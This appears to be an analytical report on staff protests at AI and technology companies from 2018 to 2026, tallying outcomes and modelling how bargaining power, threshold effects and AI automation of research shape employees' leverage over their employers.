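The table below rates disputes on the four-step scale from reversal to no change. It includes disputes in which current or former staff opposed an identifiable decision or practice connected with AI. Each campaign appears once, even if it made several demands.

| Year | Company | What staff wanted | Main channel | Outcome | Other pressures | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
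| 2018 | Google | Cancel Maven and renounce "warfare technology" | Petition | Reversal | Press, academics | Pledge on weapons removed in 2025; classified AI contract signed in 2026 |
| 2018 | Google | Not to build a security feature for military customers | Refusal to work | Partial concession | None known | Google joined the Pentagon's main cloud contract in 2022 |
| 2018 | Microsoft | Drop the JEDI bid | Open letter | No change | Few | Not applicable |
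| 2018 | Amazon | Stop selling facial recognition to police and drop partners that helped immigration enforcement | Letter | Partial concession, in 2020 | Mass protests, researchers, civil rights groups | Police ban made indefinite in 2021 |
| 2018 | Google | Openness about Dragonfly, then its cancellation | Letters | Reversal | Congress, vice president, Amnesty | No known revival |
| 2019 | Google | Remove a member of the AI ethics council | Petition | Reversal | Academics | No known revival |
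| 2020 | Google | Bring back Timnit Gebru and protect research | Letters | Procedural change | Press, academics | Diversity hiring targets dropped in 2025 |
| 2021 | Google, Amazon | Leave Project Nimbus | Letters, sit-ins | No change | Press, campaigners | Not applicable |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | Threat to leave together | Reversal | Microsoft, investors | In force |
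| 2024 | OpenAI | More priority and computing power for safety research | Separate resignations | Procedural change | Press, Congress | Safety committee still exists |
| 2024 | OpenAI | End exit terms that silenced leavers | Leaks | Reversal | Press | In force |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Four commitments on the right to warn | Open letter | Procedural change at OpenAI only | Whistleblower groups | OpenAI expanded its policy in 2026 |
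| 2024 | Microsoft | End Israeli military contracts | Petition, disruption | Partial concession, in 2025 | Press investigation | No known reversal |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Keep the nonprofit in control | Appeal to officials | Partial concession | Attorneys general, charities, Musk's lawsuit | In force, on terms agreed with two states |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Open letter | Partial concession | Customers, press | Too recent to judge |
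| 2026 | Google | Refuse classified military work | Open letter | No change | Few | Not applicable |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Find an alternative to advertising in ChatGPT, or put user data under independent control | Resignation | No change | Few | Not applicable |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Stop racing towards superintelligence | Resignation | Procedural change | Security incidents, politicians | Too recent to judge |

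This count excludes several well-known events. The Google walkout of 2018 wasn't about AI. Anthropic's managers decided to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and many managers supported "Pacing the Frontier". In his resignation letter, Mrinank Sharma didn't ask for any particular decision to change, and neither did Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI. The union drive at DeepMind has not been resolved.

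### The tally

Five of the 18 disputes led to reversals, five to partial concessions, four to procedural changes and four to refusals. Procedural changes don't count as successes here, although some may matter later.

Staff contributed to a reversal or partial concession in ten of 18 disputes (56%). They were probably the main cause in five of the 18 (28%): Maven, the security feature, the ethics council, Altman's return and OpenAI's exit terms.

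Others could reasonably draw the strict line elsewhere. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that credits both workers and the media for Google's departure from Maven. Maven and OpenAI's exit terms count as successes here because the press depended on insiders for both stories. The same was partly true of Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, so a more lenient judge could count that as a sixth success. It is not counted here because the staff protests had achieved little before the Guardian's article.

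Amazon's pause on facial recognition is easier to exclude. The paper in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* attributes the industry's retreat to public pressure and to nonprofits' research and campaigning, which encouraged workers and investors to act.

Altman's return is also an odd example of staff acting as a check on their company, since they overruled the board that oversaw it. Without that case, staff were the main cause of a change in four of 17 disputes, or 24%.

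The next table breaks down the results. Each dispute appears under its main channel, though most campaigns used several.

| Group | Disputes | Successes, generous rule | Successes, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By starting year** | | | |
| 2018–2019 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2020–2023 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024–2026 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| **By main channel** | | | |
| Letters, petitions and demonstrations | 11 | 6 | 2 |
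| Refusing work or threatening to leave together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resigning separately | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Appealing to officials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **By kind of demand** | | | |
| Contracts | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Products | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety policy and freedom to discuss it | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Corporate structure and oversight | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The disputes are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the table can show where successes cluster among them but not how likely the next petition is to succeed. Many of the groups are also tiny, so judging one case differently can change a rate a lot.

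### Did protest stop working?

The success rate appears to fall steeply after 2019. Under the generous rule, it drops from five in six in the earliest period to four in nine in the latest. Under the strict rule, it drops from three in six to one in nine. Abdalla and Boag and colleagues describe the same trend.

But part of the fall comes from which early protests people remember. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list two letters to Microsoft that accounts of those years rarely mention. In July 2018, employees delivered a petition with more than 300,000 signatures, 500 of them from staff, asking it to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. In February 2019, 290 employees opposed a $479 million army contract intended to "increase lethality". In 2019, according to Boag and colleagues, hundreds of employees at GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, also asked GitHub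 to end its own contract with ICE, and more than 700 outside developers supported them.

None of these letters got its contract cancelled. Adding them to the early period lowers its success rate under the generous rule to five in nine, close to the four in nine of recent years. Under the strict rule, the early rate falls to three in nine, compared with one in nine in recent years, a difference of two disputes. The evidence for a decline in what staff achieve mostly by themselves is therefore suggestive at best, and it is even weaker for what they achieve alongside others.

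Some outcomes from that period are also hard to rate as successes or failures. In June 2020, about 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police, partly because of what they had seen and suffered at that summer's protests. Microsoft ignored the request but soon banned police use of its facial recognition software, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan. Many other people were also demanding that ban.

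### Channels and demands

Letters and petitions succeeded in six of 11 disputes under the generous rule, more than the protesters in Abdalla's study would have predicted. Under the strict rule, they succeeded in two, the disputes over Maven and the ethics council. Petitions seem to have the most effect when customers, politicians or journalists want the same thing, and they rarely change a company's decision on their own.

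Both disputes in which staff withheld their work, or credibly threatened to, pass the strict test. That fits the high score Abdalla's protesters gave to strikes. But two cases are very few, and OpenAI's staff had job offers from Microsoft to fall back on.

None of the three campaigns that relied on separate resignations changed the disputed decision, even though the protesters rated public resignation well above petitions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people who resign, because many do so only after months of arguing inside the company, when the dispute has already proved hard to win. Some also want to warn the public and don't expect their former employer to change. Still, these cases provide no evidence that a well-publicised resignation can make a company give up a plan.

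Leaks contributed to more successes than the table shows. Besides exposing OpenAI's exit terms, insiders gave the press important material on Maven, Dragonfly and Microsoft's work for Unit 8200. But leaked training materials about Nimbus changed nothing.

Broken down by type of demand, the results are least encouraging for people worried about advanced AI. The only success in the safety policy category concerned employees' freedom to criticise OpenAI after leaving. In the two disputes about how companies develop powerful models, OpenAI staff got a new board committee and Anthropic got outside evaluators, though there is little sign that the resignation at Anthropic caused this. Both changes could prove valuable, but neither company agreed to slow down in response to staff objections.

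Staff did best on corporate structure, succeeding in all three disputes, but each success needs qualifying. In one, staff restored a chief executive. In another, Google abolished a weak advisory body that staff had only wanted to change. In the third, two state attorneys general were mostly responsible for the outcome.

The total is smaller still if it includes only successes that lasted. Of the five strict successes, the two that limited military work have eroded as Google returned to defence contracts. The other three have lasted, but none of them limits what a company may build or whom it may sell to. Some successes in which staff dissent was one of several causes do set such limits, including Amazon's ban on police use of facial recognition and Google's cancellation of Dragonfly.

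### What the record leaves out

These counts include only disputes that somebody made public. If 40 people send a letter to a vice president who doesn't act on it, the letter will probably never reach a newspaper. Prominent protests are more likely to be large, well organised and successful, so the true success rate for staff who object is almost certainly lower than 56%. If another 20 protests failed without becoming public, the generous rate would fall to 26% and the strict rate to 13%.

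Comparing the records gives some idea of how much they miss. Abdalla found that only about 40% of actions appeared in both the newspaper search and the Collective Action in Tech archive. Part of the gap arises because the archive deliberately excludes people who act alone. But protests at smaller firms are also easier to miss. In their 2021 chapter, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that seven American companies accounted for 58% of the archive's actions, and that 84% took place in North America, Europe or online.

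Outsiders tend to hear of quiet complaints only when they succeed. In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) studied 71 incidents in which AI harmed workers, most of whom had no part in building it. In one group of three cases, workers with expertise and good job prospects complained internally about software that managed or assessed them, and the employer fixed the problem each time. The researchers warn against taking this result at face value. A company has reason to publicise a complaint it resolved, while workers whose complaint fails often go to a court or a reporter, and the incident is then recorded as a lawsuit or a press campaign.

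The paper's overall success rate is harder to use. Employers fixed 26% of the incidents according to a table, but 43% to 54% for each of the three main types of harm according to the text. Those types cover all but three of the incidents, so the table and the text can't both be right.

A promise can also be recorded as a change even if the company never keeps it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of Starbucks, which promised after a newspaper report to stop scheduling the same workers to close a shop late at night and open it the next morning. Later reporting found that Starbucks had not kept the promise, but reporters seldom go back to check. The same caution applies to AI companies' internal rules, which outsiders can rarely see in operation.

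Other omissions make staff look less influential than they are. An engineer may talk a manager out of a feature in a meeting, and neither has any reason to tell a journalist. The public learned of the Ethical AI team's influence on Google's facial recognition service mainly because Google later forced out the team's leaders. Managers may also drop an idea because they expect staff to object. Google was cautious about defence work after Maven, and it probably decided not to bid for some contracts.

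Israel's terms for Nimbus and the Pentagon's wariness of Google in 2026 offer some indirect evidence of this deterrent effect, since both suggest that governments thought staff protest could lead a supplier to drop them. But the precautions customers take out of this fear can also make later protests less likely to succeed.

Resignations are probably the least visible form of dissent. In a small British survey from 2019, 16% of AI workers said they had left a company over potentially harmful products, but the survey predates ChatGPT and most of today's frontier AI companies. Later figures on departures, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024, don't include each person's reasons for leaving.

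In nearly four decades of newspaper coverage of Google and Microsoft, Abdalla found nine actions that consisted of quitting in protest, seven of them public. If those two companies had even a small fraction of the departures reported in the British survey, nearly all the people who left on principle did so without newspaper coverage. The survey didn't cover whether employers changed anything after the departures.

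## What gives staff leverage, and what automation does to it

The harm that objecting employees could do to a company matters more than their number, and it depends on how badly the company needs them. In 2018, nine Google engineers delayed a security feature by refusing to build it. In 2026, about a thousand Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, and the company kept the contract.

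### Five factors behind bargaining power

In 2020 Belfield asked why AI staff had won so much in the previous few years and whether their success would last. He used a framework from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in which bargaining power depends on being able to avoid or absorb losses as well as impose them on the other side. Of the five factors they thought decisive, Belfield judged that four favoured AI staff.

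| Factor | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Change he expected |
|---|---|---|
| The company's products | Favoured staff, because online services need constant maintenance and companies that serve the public fear its disapproval | Little |
| The structure of bargaining | Favoured employers, because few staff had unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements | Little, unless new laws strengthened unions |
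| How the company produces things | Favoured staff, because skilled people were hard to replace and a company could not carry on with a "skeleton crew" | Some loss for staff if companies moved from research to routine work |
| Economic conditions | Favoured staff, because companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find | Uncertain |
| Commitment to acting together | Favoured staff, who shared a culture and were willing to quit | Uncertain |

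He expected the two uncertain factors to decide how much leverage staff would have in the future. Nobody knew how scarce AI specialists were, since estimates of their number ran from 22,400 to 300,000, but universities were clearly training more. A larger supply would weaken staff unless demand grew as fast. Newcomers might also be less united, since they would not have spent years attending the same few small conferences, but courses in AI ethics might make them more willing to object.

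In the three-player game that Belfield saw in military AI, staff are a veto player, which is what political scientists call anyone whose agreement a change requires. Veto players are more likely to block a change if there are many of them, they want different things, and each group is united. When Belfield wrote, few leading American AI companies were working on autonomous weapons, so employees who objected only had to keep things as they were.

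### When a company should give in

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. A company should yield when:

chance that staff act × cost of losing them > value of the disputed decision

When staff leave, the company has to replace them, and it also faces delays to their work and harm to its reputation with recruits and customers. Going ahead with the decision brings the company profit, might lead to later business, and avoids any penalty for refusing.

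Sixty engineers at Corvane, the invented company that makes software for aerial photographs, say they will quit over a contract. Managers think there is a 20% chance that the engineers mean it. Replacing them would cost $200,000 each, or $12 million in all. Delays would cost another $10 million and damage to Corvane's reputation $8 million, for a total of $30 million.

| | Small contract | Very large contract |
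|---|---|---|
| Value to Corvane | $4 million | $300 million |
| Cost if the 60 engineers leave | $30 million | $30 million |
| Chance that they leave | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost of going ahead | $6 million | $6 million |
| Best choice for Corvane | Give in | Go ahead |

With the small contract, Corvane should give in once the chance of resignations passes about 13%. With the large one, it should go ahead even if the engineers were certain to leave, because losing them would cost a tenth of what the contract is worth. To change that, the engineers would need many more colleagues to join them, or colleagues who were much harder to replace.

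Corvane might still offer them something. Suppose a new ethics board would cost $2 million and cut the chance of resignations from 20% to 5%. The expected loss would fall from $6 million to $1.5 million, so the board would pay for itself while the large contract went ahead. This may be one reason companies respond to some protests by creating a new procedure.

Real managers can only guess at these numbers. They also have convictions of their own, and may fear that giving in will encourage the next protest. Google could cheaply have replaced the dozen or so employees who resigned over Maven, a contract likely to bring in much more business. If its managers made a calculation of this kind, they must have worried far more about the company's reputation and future hiring than about replacing those employees. At OpenAI in November 2023, almost everyone threatened to leave, which put nearly the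 whole value of the company at risk.

### How a protest spreads

How likely staff are to act also depends on what they see their colleagues do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the share of a group they would have to see join before they joined too. People's thresholds reflect what they could lose by joining as well as their opinions. Being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, so he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

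His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic works for a petition. Suppose that, out of 100 employees, one will sign even if nobody else does, another will sign after seeing one name, a third after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first employee signs, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 have signed.

Now suppose the employee who needed to see one name moves to a visa that ties her to the company, so she needs to see two before she signs. The first employee signs, but nobody follows. The petition gets one signature instead of 100, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

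In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The protest stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also considered groups whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in 100. The protest stops at about four people if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13.

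If only one of 100 employees signs a petition, managers may be wrong to conclude that the other 99 are content. Even when everyone signs, some may not feel strongly. Organisers can improve their chances by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough to reassure cautious colleagues.

Granovetter did not try to explain where thresholds come from, and the simplest version of his model treats all colleagues alike, though people usually care more about what their own team does. But the model shows how a company can weaken a protest without changing anyone's mind, either by making it riskier for a few early participants to join or by making it harder for employees to see who has already joined.

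### What has changed since 2020

Staff at one company can no longer expect to veto military AI, if they ever could. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's, according to Nolan. If the staff of each of these six companies had an even chance of blocking a contract, the Pentagon would fail to find a supplier less than 2% of the time, because all six would have to refuse, compared with half the time if there were only one possible supplier. This assumes each company decides independently, which is why employees of Google and OpenAI tried in 2026 to arrange a joint refusal.

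Rivals also raise the value of going ahead, since a company that refuses gives its competitor the income and a closer relationship with the customer. Contracts have grown too. Google and Amazon share $1.2 billion from Nimbus, 80 times Google's part of the first Maven contract. Even that is a small sum for companies of their size, and the penalty for refusing may now matter more than the fee. The calculation for Corvane should count a threat like the one the Pentagon carried out against Anthropic as part of the contract's value, which could make a small contract equivalent to a very large one.

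Belfield thought public opinion would protect staff at companies that serve consumers, and contrasted Google with Palantir, which depends on a few big clients. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI amended its Pentagon deal while ChatGPT customers were boycotting it, but Google, which has billions of users, did not amend its own. Anthropic is closer to Palantir, with more than 80% of its revenue coming from business customers, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The article also cites a forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. A consumer boycott of Anthropic would therefore do limited damage, though business customers could also object.

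Layoffs have made protest riskier for ordinary staff. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organised workers at 28 American workplaces, from large technology companies to start-ups and nonprofits. One said a second round of layoffs "made everybody scared", because people worried that organising would get them laid off next. After layoffs at another company, managers offered every employee money to leave. Most took it, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved.

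Some of those who took the money could not find jobs that paid as well, and several interviewees, including engineers, were unemployed, some for well over a year. A threat to quit is not very convincing from people in that position. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie them to their employer, had to be careful about supporting a union at all. But layoffs also pushed some people to organise, and one union used its bargaining power to win better severance pay. Sum and colleagues recruited partly through activist networks and did not focus on frontier AI companies, so their interviews are better evidence about technology workers in general than about leading AI researchers.

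Employees also find it harder to reach one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who quit Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One company in Sum and colleagues' study shut down its messaging system for several weeks after learning of a union drive. Some organisers said remote work helped them meet out of managers' sight, but others said people were less willing to take risks for colleagues they never met. In Granovetter's terms, employees' thresholds for joining may stay the same while they see fewer of the people who have already joined.

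A small number of researchers have gained leverage. Belfield cites a 2018 report that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Such offers show how much a company values these researchers, and Alex Turner relied on this in 2026 when he tried to persuade Google's most valuable scientists to oppose the Pentagon contract. But high pay also gives researchers more to lose, particularly when much of it is equity that vests gradually.

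The terms on which staff bargain have shifted slightly in their favour. OpenAI has stopped threatening departing employees who criticise it, and DeepMind's London staff may soon have a recognised union. Employees can also have some power as shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's founders and employees could together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the company's board. But employees could not do this without the founders, so this power is of little use to staff who oppose the founders.

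The evidence on unity is thinner. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) writes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, but she relies on a few recent accounts and has no measurements of her own. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a division at Anthropic among true believers in the company's mission, people hoping to profit from its sale of shares, and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The July 2026 joint statement on the pace of AI showed some unity across companies, but it is easier to agree on a request that managers also support than to stay united against them.

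Belfield was right to focus on the supply of talent and the unity of staff. But he treated talent mostly as one market, and since then a few researchers have become far more valuable while many engineers have become easier to replace. He also gave little attention to rival suppliers and to governments that punish refusal, which influenced the outcomes of the 2026 disputes at least as much as talent and unity did.

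### How much of the work AI already does

Belfield's claim that a technology company can't carry on with a skeleton crew may be the part of his account that has aged worst. Even before AI could write much software, Elon Musk cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 after buying it in 2022, and the site kept running, with some faults. Building the next frontier model is much harder than keeping an existing website online, but AI companies now use their own models for a large part of that work.

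AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing for its share sale, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, each engineer there added over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

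Besides coding, engineers choose what to build, check results and decide what to try next. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this other work becomes the bottleneck when AI speeds up coding. If engineers spent half their time on coding and AI made that half 45 times as fast, they would finish the whole job only about 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double their speed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI is also taking over parts of this other work.

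A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

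These observations concern how much work AI does, but the companies have not yet begun to operate with few employees. Alphabet's workforce has more than doubled since the Maven protest, and OpenAI has grown from 770 employees in November 2023 to several thousand. Technology companies have laid off many people over the same period, but Altman has said some of them blame AI for cuts that had other causes.

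The claim that AI companies will soon need far fewer researchers is a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the final step, an AI that designs its own successor, has not been achieved and is not inevitable.

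According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, automating research is the core of the company's business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, but it based this on its expectations of future models. People still direct the work, and Anthropic has said it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

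### Fewer people who can refuse

When a company needs fewer people, fewer of them have the power to hurt it by refusing to work. In the earlier example of Corvane's small contract, if AI agents could now do most of what the 60 engineers did, replacing the engineers would cost $3 million instead of $12 million, and delays would cost $5 million instead of $10 million. With the same $8 million for reputation, the total would fall from $30 million to $16 million. A 20% chance of resignations would then have an expected cost of $3.2 million, less than the $4 million contract, so Corvane would go ahead even though the engineers were as determined as before and the contract was no bigger.

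Some insiders think automation is already weakening staff leverage. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it was reducing staff numbers across the industry and making it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Google's work on Maven. Laura Nolan said that companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might replace engineers. These are informed opinions about a general trend. No public evidence shows that an AI company has ignored a particular protest because AI could do the protesters' work, and Google had enough other reasons to sign its contract in 2026.

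Smaller teams also make it easier to keep a secret. Suppose each person on a troubling project has a 1% chance of telling a journalist or an official about it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 87% on a team of 200 and under 10% on a team of ten. The press learned about Maven, Dragonfly and OpenAI's exit terms from insiders, so losing such leaks could matter as much as the loss of bargaining power.

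One reply is that each of the remaining people may matter more. If ten researchers direct a company's thousands of AI agents, losing one researcher means losing a tenth of the people who understand what the agents are doing. Delays may also set a company back further. If progress is twice as fast, a company that loses a month to a dispute falls behind by what used to be two months' work. Ten people who know one another can also agree on a joint threat more easily than 10,000 strangers.

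The very high pay of some researchers supports this reply for now. But a company can choose ten people for their loyalty, make them very rich and keep track of their complaints, none of which it could easily do with 10,000. The ten are also more likely to be the executives and senior scientists who favoured the disputed decision. And they will stay scarce only while AI can't do their part of the work, which companies are now trying to automate. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the increase in their leverage could be brief.

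The other reply is that people who leave can still inform the public. Automation reduces the cost of replacing Corvane's engineers but not the $8 million in damage to its reputation, whose share of the total cost rises from about a quarter to half. An employee the company could replace in an afternoon may still have seen a failed safety test, and can describe it to a regulator. This leverage depends more on legal protection and an audience willing to act than on the employee's skill.

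In a related argument, Reis says AI workers deserve attention because governments often rely on powerful technology companies and so hesitate to restrain them, which makes pressure from inside more valuable. She also argues that engineers, while building a system, influence whose values it reflects. That influence shrinks as they hand more of the building to AI. They may also become less useful as witnesses, because people can report only what they have seen and understood, and an engineer who spends all day approving AI-written code may understand much less of the system than one who wrote the code.
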